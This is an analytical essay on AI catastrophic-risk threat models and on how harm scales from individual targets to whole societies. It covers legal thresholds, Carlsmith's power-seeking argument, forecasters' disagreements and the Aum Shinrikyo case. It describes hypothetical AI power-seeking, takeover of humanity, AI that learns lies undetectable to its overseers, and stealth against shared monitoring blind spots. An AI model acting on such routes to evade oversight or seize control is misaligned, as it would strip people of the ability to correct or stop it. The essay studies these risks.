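# The gap between harming individual targets and causing large-scale catastrophe

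## What separates harm to a target from harm to a society

The gap between harming individual targets and causing large-scale catastrophe matters a good deal in arguments about catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence. An adversary, whether a person, a group, a state or an AI system, may be able to deceive, hack or kill almost anyone it chooses and still leave the surrounding society much as it was. Anyone who writes a threat model (an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, with what means, and what could stop them) therefore has to explain both how the adversary reaches its targets and how the damage then grows enough to change a whole country.

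Suppose an adversary writes to a person for a week, and nine times out of ten the person then hands over their savings or the password to their employer's network. Against one person, it could hardly do better. But the person's country also has banks that freeze transfers, police who compare complaints, and engineers who restore computers from backups, and the 90% success rate doesn't measure how well the adversary would do against them. To affect the country, the adversary has to reach either a great many people or the few on whom many others depend. It has to do this before somebody stops it, and the damage has to persist despite efforts to repair it.

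How many people, and how much damage, depends on what counts as affecting a country. Published definitions lie surprisingly far apart.

### Levels of harm

Local harm is limited to specific people, one organisation or one place. A large-scale outcome is an effect on a whole society, such as mass death, national economic breakdown or a change in who governs. A global catastrophe means millions of deaths or a comparable worldwide loss. An existential catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Disempowerment, humanity's loss of meaningful control over its future, is hard to place on this scale because it can happen while everyone survives.

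*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, divides the levels of harm differently. Its lowest level covers individual and local harms, such as a self-driving car crash, a biased hiring system, or a power cut in one region. Grey and Segerie estimate that such harms already affect thousands to hundreds of thousands of people. The catastrophic level begins when a risk affects about 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 million people, and humanity can still recover. The existential level covers risks from which humanity cannot recover.

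That scale jumps from a regional power cut to 800 million people, with no good place for harm to a whole society, the level that matters in most of the cases people argue about. Only India and China hold a tenth of humanity, so the complete breakdown of the United States, Japan or Nigeria would fall short of the catastrophic line if it stayed inside the country's borders. Yet Grey and Segerie list a cyberattack that cripples one nation's financial system among their catastrophic examples, so they can't be applying the 10% figure very strictly.

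A count of victims also leaves out whether anyone can stop the harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, therefore separates severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, from persistence, which is how hard the event is to interrupt. It sorts twelve scenarios from the literature into three degrees of loss of control, which roughly means that humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily, and its cost stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

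The measurement behind this is rough. Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, on scales from 0 to 100 that they call arbitrary, so their graph is weak evidence about how the two differ. They also left out disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain. The distinction between severity and persistence is still useful, because an explosion can kill hundreds of people and be over in a second, while a computer worm may do little to each machine and keep going for years. Adversaries who want to change a society usually need some of both.

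*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the most severe harms into three outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. By its definitions, a disaster that killed a billion people would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild and still had a real say in what came next. The paper adds that the claim that AI could cause severe disruption is weaker than the claim that it could cause any of these three outcomes.

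### Where laws and companies draw the line

California enacted SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The act defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

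The original version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, and did not require that the harm come from a single incident. The New York State Senate's bill S. 8828 repealed that article and adopted California's definition almost word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the final wording, which has the same thresholds as California's: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damages, from a single incident. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

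So the amendment roughly halved the number of victims required, but it also ruled out adding up harm across separate incidents. Suppose an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction, defrauds 20,000 people of $60,000 each. The total, $1.2 billion, appears to be enough under New York's original wording. Under the present wording in both states, it is enough only if the frauds make up a single incident, and neither law defines "incident" in that sense. (Both define "critical safety incident", but that is a different term and doesn't help here.) New York also excludes any fall in the value of equity from property loss, so a fall in share prices alone would not count, however large.

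OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold for "severe harm": thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. The harm need not come from a single incident. But OpenAI gives a capability its closest tracking only if the risk meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or nobody can feasibly put it right. This excludes slow harms that could still be fixed. Autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources, is a partial exception. OpenAI lists it as an area for further research, and for this capability it counts illegal activities that "collectively" amount to severe harm. These definitions date from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI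 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

OpenAI also uses the lower threshold. On May 28, 2026, it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's systemic risks include a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges there that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. An accident that killed 60 people would exceed the framework's threshold but fall short of the first document's by a factor of thirty or more.

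A 2026 expert survey from MIT set its threshold at one million deaths. That is 20,000 times California's number, and the gap is wider still because California also counts serious injuries. None of these figures is wrong. California's legislature wanted developers to publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents within 15 days, and a low threshold makes sense for early warning. But a model can pose "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense by endangering 51 people, so such a finding is not by itself evidence that the model could harm California as a society.

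### From capability to outcome

A highly skilled adversary must still get through several steps to harm a society. It needs access to a target that matters and a way to act through that access. The action must then have a serious effect. Many stolen passwords, for example, give access only to an inbox. The damage has to spread beyond the first victim or organisation. The response has to fail, because nobody notices the damage or because those who notice lack the authority or tools, or act too late. Finally, recovery has to fail or take very long. Losing a payment system for two days disrupts a country, but if the loss lasts a year, people will have lost their jobs, their businesses and possibly their government.

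Sienicki and Sienicki set out a longer version of this sequence. It runs from a hazardous process involving AI to real-world effects, then to large-scale propagation, failure of effective intervention, civilisation-scale catastrophe, failure of preservation or recovery, and an existential outcome. Their central rule is that each transition "requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument". They are concerned with the later transitions, but the rule applies equally to the earlier ones.

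Each step in a threat model needs its own evidence, a rule that is easy to agree with and then break. Suppose a careful experiment established that an adversary can talk nine people in ten out of their passwords. That result is good evidence about what happens in one conversation, but not about how quickly a bank would spot the pattern, because the experiment didn't include a bank. Likewise, a test in which an AI agent breaks into a practice network provides evidence about access and perhaps about effect, but not about how long a hospital would need to restore its records, which depends on the hospital. If a threat model only asserts its later steps, stronger evidence for the early ones doesn't fill that gap.

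Stix and colleagues treat access as separate from capability, though people often combine the two. They distinguish an AI system's abilities from its deployment context (what people use it for, and where), its affordances (the resources and openings it has) and its permissions (what it may do with them). On this view, the same model could be harmless on an isolated test machine and very dangerous with an administrator's login at an electricity company. They also argue that the gap may narrow without any effort by attackers, because economic and strategic pressure will lead people to give AI systems wider access in higher-stakes settings. They think society will probably at some point reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability for a malfunction or a misaligned goal to cause loss of control. The argument is theoretical, and they put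 no probability on any particular scenario. It is still the right kind of argument for the claim that the gap will close, because it addresses access and doesn't rely only on growing capability.

The rule also applies to sceptics. Showing that one transition is blocked lowers the risk along that route, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn that other routes may avoid the blockage. They also say that the steps need not come in order, since some can happen together and a process can enter the sequence partway through. Permanent disempowerment might involve no disaster, so somebody who looked only for attacks and victims would miss it. In their outline, people hand consequential decisions to AI systems, meaningful human agency erodes, and people lose any realistic means of taking the decisions back. They say that delegation alone isn't enough to cause permanent disempowerment, because people may keep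 the power to overrule or replace the systems.

### Five routes to scale

Harm can grow from one victim to very many in different ways. *Repetition* means attacking many targets one after another or in parallel, and each further target requires another attempt. In *self-propagation*, the harm spreads by itself, as a pathogen or a computer worm does, and the total depends on how many new victims each victim produces. Starting from one victim, the total passes 10,000 within thirteen rounds if each victim produces two more. If each produces only 0.9 on average, the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of ten victims.

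A *critical node* is a person, system or supplier on which many others depend, so one successful attack affects them all. A *cascade* is a chain in which one failure causes others beyond the first target, as when a power cut stops the water pumps and the lack of water closes a hospital. *Accumulation* is the slow build-up of many small harms until institutions weaken or fail. It can happen without a campaign and in full view, because no single harm may be large enough to make anyone act.

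Actual events often combine these routes. A worm may start from a software supplier, for example, using a critical node to begin self-propagation. Distinguishing the routes still matters because different things stop them and legal thresholds treat them very unequally. The phrase "a single incident" describes the fall of a critical node well enough, and probably a cascade too, if a court would follow the chain of causes. It fits repetition badly and hardly fits accumulation at all.

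### How detection limits repetition, and when it doesn't

Whether an attack grows or stops depends heavily on the response. Sienicki and Sienicki express the general contest as a "capability-control gap", G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI(t) is the consequential things AI systems can do at time t, and C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to monitor, constrain and interrupt them. They concede that neither term has an agreed scale, that a widening gap doesn't prove control inadequate because there may be margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. The formula helps frame the question but can't be used for calculation. The chance that defenders detect any one attempt is a narrower quantity that does allow some arithmetic.

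The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe a real adversary. Attempts are independent, and each succeeds with probability 0.9. Defenders detect each attempt with probability 0.02, whether or not it succeeds, and the first detection ends the campaign.

The expected number of undetected attempts before the first detection is (1 − 0.02)/0.02, which is 49. Since 90% of those succeed, the adversary can expect about 44 successes on average, though half of all such campaigns end by the 35th attempt. If every success were a killing, the average campaign would be horrifying, but it would still fall short of the more than 50 victims in California's definition. There is also the question of whether 44 separate murders count as one incident.

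If the adversary never failed, its expected number of successes would rise from 44 to 49. If it instead kept its old success rate and halved its chance of detection to 0.01, the number would double to about 89. Past a certain point, this adversary therefore gains little from more skill against the individual target and much more from stealth. Yet demonstrations of capability typically measure the success rate.

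Suppose the adversary wants 10,000 successes. If nine in ten attempts succeed, that takes about 11,100 attempts. With a 2% chance of detection each time, the probability that none is detected is 0.98^11,100, or about 1 in 10^97. For an even chance of finishing undetected, the detection rate d has to satisfy (1 − d)^11,100 = 0.5, which gives d ≈ 0.00006, or about 1 in 16,000 per attempt. The adversary has to become about 320 times harder to detect, and stay that way while thousands of victims share information with each other.

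This is a strong argument against reaching a society through repetition, but two of its assumptions can fail. The weaker is that detection ends the campaign. If the adversary can launch all 11,100 attempts within an hour and the defenders need a day to act on an alarm, they will detect about 220 attempts, but the adversary will still have its 10,000 successes. Detection protects the remaining targets only if the defenders can act before the attack is over.

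The other assumption is that the attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. This is false when targets have a shared vulnerability, a weakness that can make many of them fail together. Suppose 10,000 companies run the same program, and the adversary has found what may be a flaw in it, with a 0.9 chance that the flaw works. If each attack succeeded independently with probability 0.9, about 9,000 companies would fall, give or take a few dozen, and the chance of all 10,000 falling would be less than 1 in 10^457. With a shared flaw, either every company falls, with probability 0.9, or none does. The average is 9,000 in both cases, so the average alone doesn't show the difference.

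Detection can likewise fail everywhere at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the defenders rely on monitoring software with the same blind spot and never detect this method of attack, and that otherwise they detect 2% of attempts, as before. The average detection rate is then 1%. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of being detected, the chance of completing 11,100 of them undetected would be about 1 in 10^48. The actual chance is one half, because half of the time the defenders cannot detect any of the attempts. The error comes entirely from treating a shared weakness as thousands of independent ones, and more data on the average rate would not correct it.

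How common such weaknesses are is an empirical question. Sienicki and Sienicki raise it for AI in particular: if essential institutions come to depend on the same models, infrastructure or decision processes, their failures may become correlated where they used to be isolated. They add that this doesn't establish an existential outcome. Relying on the same program also helps defenders, since one repair protects all 10,000 companies, and an adversary that waits too long can no longer use the flaw. Even if the adversary acts in time, the flaw only lets the attack spread. Whether 10,000 disabled companies amount to a national breakdown depends on what they do and how long they stay down. Recovery is harder when failures coincide, because the companies compete for the same repair crews and have fewer working companies to borrow equipment from.

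## A six-step argument about AI, and where forecasters disagree with it

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a threat model for a widely discussed danger, that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. It gives both an argument and a probability for each step. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report while working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He treated serious damage and its growth into a total loss of human power as separate premises, so readers can see how much his final probability depends on the gap between them.

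### The six premises

The argument is about "APS" systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives, and it understands fairly well what gaining power would let it do. The worry is that such a system will often have a reason to seek power, because power helps with most objectives.

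In 2021, Carlsmith assigned the probabilities below to the argument's premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The short names for the premises come from later reviews.

1. *Timelines* (65%). By 2070, APS systems are technically possible and somebody can afford to build them.
2. *Incentives* (80%). People have strong reasons to build these systems and put them to use.
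3. *Alignment difficulty* (40%). Flaws in a system's objectives can lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended. Building systems that would never do so on any input they meet in use is much harder than building systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. *High-impact failures* (65%). Some deployed systems do meet such inputs and seek power with large effects. As a rough threshold, Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage in total, in 2021 dollars.
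5. *Disempowerment* (40%). Some of this power-seeking, taken together, grows until practically all of humanity has lost power for good.
6. *Catastrophe* (95%). That loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

The probabilities for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 0.208, and the other three multiply to 0.247. The product of all six is 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit the premises, and he considers all of these estimates tentative. When he tried low-end and high-end guesses for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note saying his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he left the six original figures in place. To pass 10% by changing only one of them, he would have to raise either alignment difficulty or disempowerment from 40% to about 78%. Raising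 any one of the other four to 100% would not be enough.

### From a trillion dollars to a total loss of power

A trillion dollars of damage is a thousand times the property loss that California's law counts as catastrophic, but it is still very far from the end of human control. Carlsmith compares it to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, sixteen times the threshold, and the country kept its institutions. The trillion dollars need not come from a single incident or a single AI system, so harms from many incidents and systems can add up to it.

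Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", and he lists what it might take: secrecy, hacking, computing power, money, automated factories, human helpers, political influence and weapons. Each has limits. An AI that outperforms every individual expert may still lose to large organisations with the best available technology, including other AI systems that do what people want. The usefulness of hacking skill depends on the defences of the time, which should be better than those of 2021. Some kinds of research and manufacturing need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which are hard to hide.

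People may also notice the problem and stop it, which Carlsmith calls correction. He expects weaker systems to misbehave first in ways that people can contain, which he calls warning shots. These could lead to product recalls, new laws or even international bans. High-profile nuclear accidents, for instance, helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power.

Carlsmith still put disempowerment as high as 40%, partly because a power-seeking AI, unlike radioactive contamination, would work against the people trying to contain it. Developers may also learn the wrong lesson from warning shots. If they penalise a system for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect. A more capable system can better predict which attempts would fail, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. Even if everybody understands the danger, the least careful companies and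 governments may carry on, and their competitors may follow. He compares this to climate change, noting that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

The 40% also applies only to a trillion-dollar disaster that happens after safe systems have turned out to be much harder to build, people have deployed unsafe ones anyway, and the response to earlier warnings has been inadequate. Somebody who imagines today's institutions facing one badly behaved AI is answering a different and easier question. But Carlsmith explains the number in only a few sentences. He says that the difference between the two outcomes is very big, that things would still look dire by then, and that the world might or might not respond effectively. He gives no model or data to show why those considerations lead to 40% rather than 10% or 80%.

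### What the superforecasters thought

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters about the six premises. These were people it had selected for their unusually accurate predictions on short-term questions. Open Philanthropy paid for the project. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom the project classed as AI experts, answered on their own. More superforecasters then joined them on a shared platform where they could challenge one another. Everyone could update their answers in a final round in May 2023, and the published figures are the medians of their last answers.

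| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Carlsmith's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.7 |
| *Product of these three* | *21%* | *42%* | *0.5* |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |
| *Product of these three* | *25%* | *0.5%* | *49* |
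| *Product of all six* | *5.1%* | *0.2%* | *25* |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 1% | 5 |

The superforecasters thought it about twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people would be able to build APS systems, would have strong reasons to, and would find safe ones much harder to make. Multiplying their estimates for the last three steps gives a probability about fifty times smaller than his. They therefore disagree with him mostly about how far the harm would go once the systems are in use, and the largest difference is on disempowerment, where their estimate is an eighth of his.

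Only part of the fiftyfold difference is about scale. High-impact failures and disempowerment together account for a factor of about 21. The remaining factor of 2.4 comes from the catastrophe premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. A forecaster could give that premise a low probability because a future run by AI systems might turn out well, regardless of how hard it is for an AI to take over.

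The six median answers multiply to 0.2%, but the superforecasters' stated overall figure was 1%. The two figures can be consistent, because the medians don't show which high answers went with which low ones. Suppose three people judge two premises. Ann gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, Ben gives 10% and 90%, and Cara gives 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives 9%, 9% and 1%, and the median of those products is 9%.

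Some individuals also gave totals that didn't match their own answers. In the 2022 round, one superforecaster's six figures multiplied to 0.4%, but the same person put the overall risk at 15%. That can be reasonable if catastrophe could arrive by routes outside the six premises, but it may also be inconsistency. The medians didn't match consistently either. In 2022 they multiplied to 0.9%, above the median stated total of 0.3%, while in 2023 the product was below the stated total. So the table shows fairly well where the two sides disagree, but it is poor evidence of how far apart they are overall, which could be a factor of 5 or of 25.

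The superforecasters also disagreed among themselves. Their 2022 answers on disempowerment ranged from near zero to 70%, with a median of 13.5%. The median had fallen to 5% by May 2023, but new people had joined, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from forecasters changing their minds. Open Philanthropy had separately asked philosophers and AI researchers to review the report, and their answers on disempowerment ranged from below 1% to 95%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave the 95%, expected an inadequate response even after very damaging failures. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave 20%. He thought correction would be relatively easy unless AI capabilities grew explosively or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time.

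Carlsmith said that he had moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone, especially on long-range questions, where they have less of a track record. He also said he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did, though outsiders can't check this. His point about track records is a good one, because nobody has shown that people who accurately forecast next year's elections can do the same for events in 2070. But it doesn't favour his own figures, since he has no long-range record either, and he warns that he and the people he talks to about AI risk are heavily selected for being concerned about it.

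### Could an AI do that much damage and still be stoppable?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, argued that the estimate was too low. In Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he put the risk at about 77%. One of his objections concerns the gap between serious damage and disempowerment. An AI has to be very capable to do enormous damage, but if it is much more capable than that, nobody will be able to correct it. Soares thinks the range between these two levels of capability is narrow. If he is right, the trillion-dollar failures that would frighten governments into acting may never happen, or may happen too late to help. An AI that did cause that much damage would also probably go on to take over, so the probability of the disempowerment premise should be far above 40%.

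Soares thinks the main obstacle to an AI overpowering everybody is the quality of its thinking. His example is an AI that designs microscopic machines, which spread undetected into every human bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. He thinks the design is the hard part, because ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, already exist in every living cell, and an AI with an internet connection could hire people to do the laboratory work. He also expects ability to rise in jumps. Understanding 90% of how such a machine would work doesn't give its designer 90% of the effect, and he says he could do things with 100,000 hours of trained software engineers' time that he couldn't do with a million hours of six-year-olds' time.

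Carlsmith replied point by point in the same document. He thought that almost being able to build such machines might already allow some impressive things, and that technologies tend to improve gradually. The first powered planes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time before any could cross an ocean. He found the comparison between engineers and six-year-olds more convincing. He also observed that without nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking, it is harder to explain how an AI could overpower everyone. Soares answered that routes of this kind were easily enough for his argument.

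Soares's scenario would close the gap completely if it could happen, because self-propagation would leave no time for detection or recovery. But the scenario depends on somebody being able to design a lethal, self-spreading molecular machine without years of failed experiments, and ribosomes show only that molecular machines can exist. The comparison with planes also has a weakness, because early aviators had no reason to hide their failures. An AI that expected people to stop it might do nothing visible until its design worked, so gradual progress could look like a sudden jump from outside.

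### Does splitting the argument lower the answer?

Soares and several other reviewers also objected to the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, calls the problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". Almost any conclusion will look unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps, because people hesitate to give any step 99% and each added step lowers the total further. A cautious person who gives every premise 80% will give the same conclusion 51% if it is divided into three premises, 26% with six and 11% with ten.

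Carlsmith accepts that this can happen, and adds that people may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true. He also notes that the conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false, so he treats his total as a lower bound. He replies that some outcomes do need many things to happen, and that an argument with fewer premises can hide this. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. The check is weak, as he more or less admits, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps.

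Soares assigned the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. His total is about 17 times Carlsmith's with the same number of stages, so the number of stages can't explain their disagreement. They differ most on the last premise, that misaligned systems in use would disempower people on an existential scale, which Carlsmith put at 20% and Soares at 95%. Soares also argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If it needs five, each with a probability of 80%, the chance of survival is 33%. Dividing an outcome into stages can therefore bias the estimate in either direction, depending on which outcome the author divides.

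The superforecasters also answered a question that wasn't divided into stages. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that losing control of it would end humanity or drastically reduce its prospects by 2200. Multiplied, these give 2.4%, about twelve times the product of their six median answers. This fits the objection, but the question also covered 130 more years, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the use of stages.

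Since both sides answered the same six questions, the objection casts more doubt on the totals than on the comparison between them. It could still affect the comparison, because failing to imagine that earlier premises are true would distort the later answers most, and those are where the superforecasters' figures are low. One superforecaster was certain that people would have strong incentives to build APS systems and that safe ones would be much harder to make, but gave a 1 in 100,000 chance of a trillion dollars' damage. That forecaster may have had extraordinary confidence that problems would be corrected, or might have forgotten the earlier premises by the time they reached the fourth.

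### Catastrophe and extinction in other forecasts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants forecast two levels of harm. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. The tournament's domain experts gave 12% and 3%.

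Dividing the second figure by the first implies that superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe about an 18% chance of ending in extinction, and experts 25%. These figures are rough, because dividing medians is no safer than multiplying them. The two groups' estimates of the chance that AI would kill 800 million people differed by a factor of nearly six, but their estimates of the chance that extinction would follow were fairly close. Together with Good Judgment's results, this suggests that much of the disagreement is about whether the harm would grow from a trillion dollars of damage to hundreds of millions of deaths. This is tentative, because the studies asked different people, and disempowerment need not involve mass death.

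The institute later brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together to find out what would change their minds. Questions about alignment mattered most to the concerned group, while the sceptics gave more weight to the development of lethal technologies and to demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. New results on whether alignment is difficult might therefore leave many sceptics unmoved.

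*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an expert survey from MIT, gives much higher numbers. It questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030.

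The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as they were. AI systems with dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, just ahead of AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With "pragmatic" safeguards, both estimates fell to 12%. The estimate for misalignment, the category closest to Carlsmith's argument, fell from about 17% to 9%, and no risk's estimate fell below 5%.

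These figures are much higher than the superforecasters' 1% by 2070, but the survey's "catastrophic" level begins at much less harm. A risk reaches it by causing more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable harm to things like democracy. The financial threshold is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and Hurricane Katrina, at about $160 billion, would pass it. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some AI risks may already cost more than that every year. An expert could reasonably give 20% while thinking mainly of fraud or hacking losses and regarding a million deaths as very unlikely.

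The 18 risks also should not be combined, because the categories overlap and one event could count under several of them. Treating each as an independent 10% chance would give an 85% probability of at least one catastrophe within five years, but Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading and never asked for a joint probability. They also acknowledge that their panelists were AI risk specialists with no record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and that each expert rated the risks they work on.

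Saeri and colleagues report that earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, with the threshold at 800 million deaths. Their own highest figure is at least sixty times larger. Some of the difference must reflect how much harder it is to kill 800 million people than to cause $100 billion of losses, and some must reflect who answered. Separating the two effects would require asking the same panel about both thresholds.

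## Aum Shinrikyo and the difficulty of mass killing

Forecasts of mass death depend partly on how hard it is to kill a great many people deliberately, and very few private groups have tried. The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to hasten an apocalypse that he believed only his followers would survive. In March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people.

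*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes much of what happened inside the cult. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed former senior members, some of them on death row.

### Money, people and time

The cult was rich and well staffed. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* by Philipp Bleek, a weapons researcher who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study. Japanese police estimated the cult's wealth that year at around ¥100 billion, then roughly $1 billion, according to the Cult Education Institute's *25 years after Tokyo subway attack*. A University of Pittsburgh lecture gives about $1.5 billion. It is less clear how much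 of this the cult spent on weapons, though Bleek writes that it was willing to spend millions of dollars on them.

Danzig and colleagues count about 100 members who worked on the sarin plant. The head of the biological weapons program had a degree in veterinary medicine and had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult began its biological work in 1990, about five years before the Tokyo attack, but paused it for more than a year during that time.

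Aum Shinrikyo could kill individuals long before it had a working chemical weapon. In 1989 members strangled a follower who wanted to leave. Later that year they murdered a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

The cult was less successful with nerve agents. Nearly all its attempts to assassinate people with VX and similar agents failed. Bleek writes that all of them did, but Japanese courts convicted members of murdering a man in Osaka with VX in December 1994. Earlier that year, the cult had released sarin in Matsumoto near the homes of three judges who were hearing a case against it. The judges survived, but eight other people died, as The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* recounts.

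### What the Tokyo attack did

Japan's Ministry of Justice counts more than 5,800 people injured in the subway attack, based on who received victims' benefits. Other counts range from about 5,000 to 6,252. Few of the injuries were serious, according to The Strategist, which attributes the low death toll to a crude delivery method. The attack would still probably count as catastrophic under the AI laws of California and New York, under which more than 50 deaths or serious injuries are enough.

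The Tokyo subway attack didn't change who governed Japan or stop the economy from working. Danzig and colleagues say that the cult rushed the attack because it expected a police raid. The police raided its compounds anyway and arrested its leader, Shoko Asahara. A month after the subway attack, two men with very little money and no organization or chemists to help them killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb.

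The University of Pittsburgh lecture repeats a claim that police found enough sarin in the cult's facilities to kill 4.2 million people. Whatever the cult actually had, such figures come from dividing a quantity by a lethal dose. They would be accurate only if every dose reached exactly one person and nobody escaped, so they leave out most of what makes mass killing difficult.

### What stood between the agent and the deaths

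The biological programme seems to have harmed nobody. In 1990 members drove trucks in and around Tokyo, spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Imperial Palace and the parliament. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Attempts with anthrax in 1993 also harmed nobody. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

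Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either organism. He also calls the failure overdetermined, because even with one, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it, avoid infecting its own members, and expose many other people to it.

Part of the difficulty was practical skill. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said at the study's launch that a suitably trained person can make a chemical agent by following a recipe, but that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Such tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to write down. The cult's expert had trained on viruses and lacked this knowledge of bacteria.

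Secrecy made the shortage of expertise worse. About a dozen leaders did the most sensitive work themselves, which reduced the risk of a leak but cut the programmes off from skilled people elsewhere. The hierarchy let Asahara start and fund a weapons programme just by ordering it, but his lieutenants exaggerated their progress to please him, and he gave power and money to people with poor judgement.

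Danzig and colleagues call the police's pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax", and Japan had no law that specifically banned making poison gas. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building in 1993, officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Even this weak pressure disrupted the cult's weapons work. In 1990, police investigating an unrelated land fraud arrested three leaders, and the cult dismantled its chemical and biological facilities because it assumed that a raid was coming.

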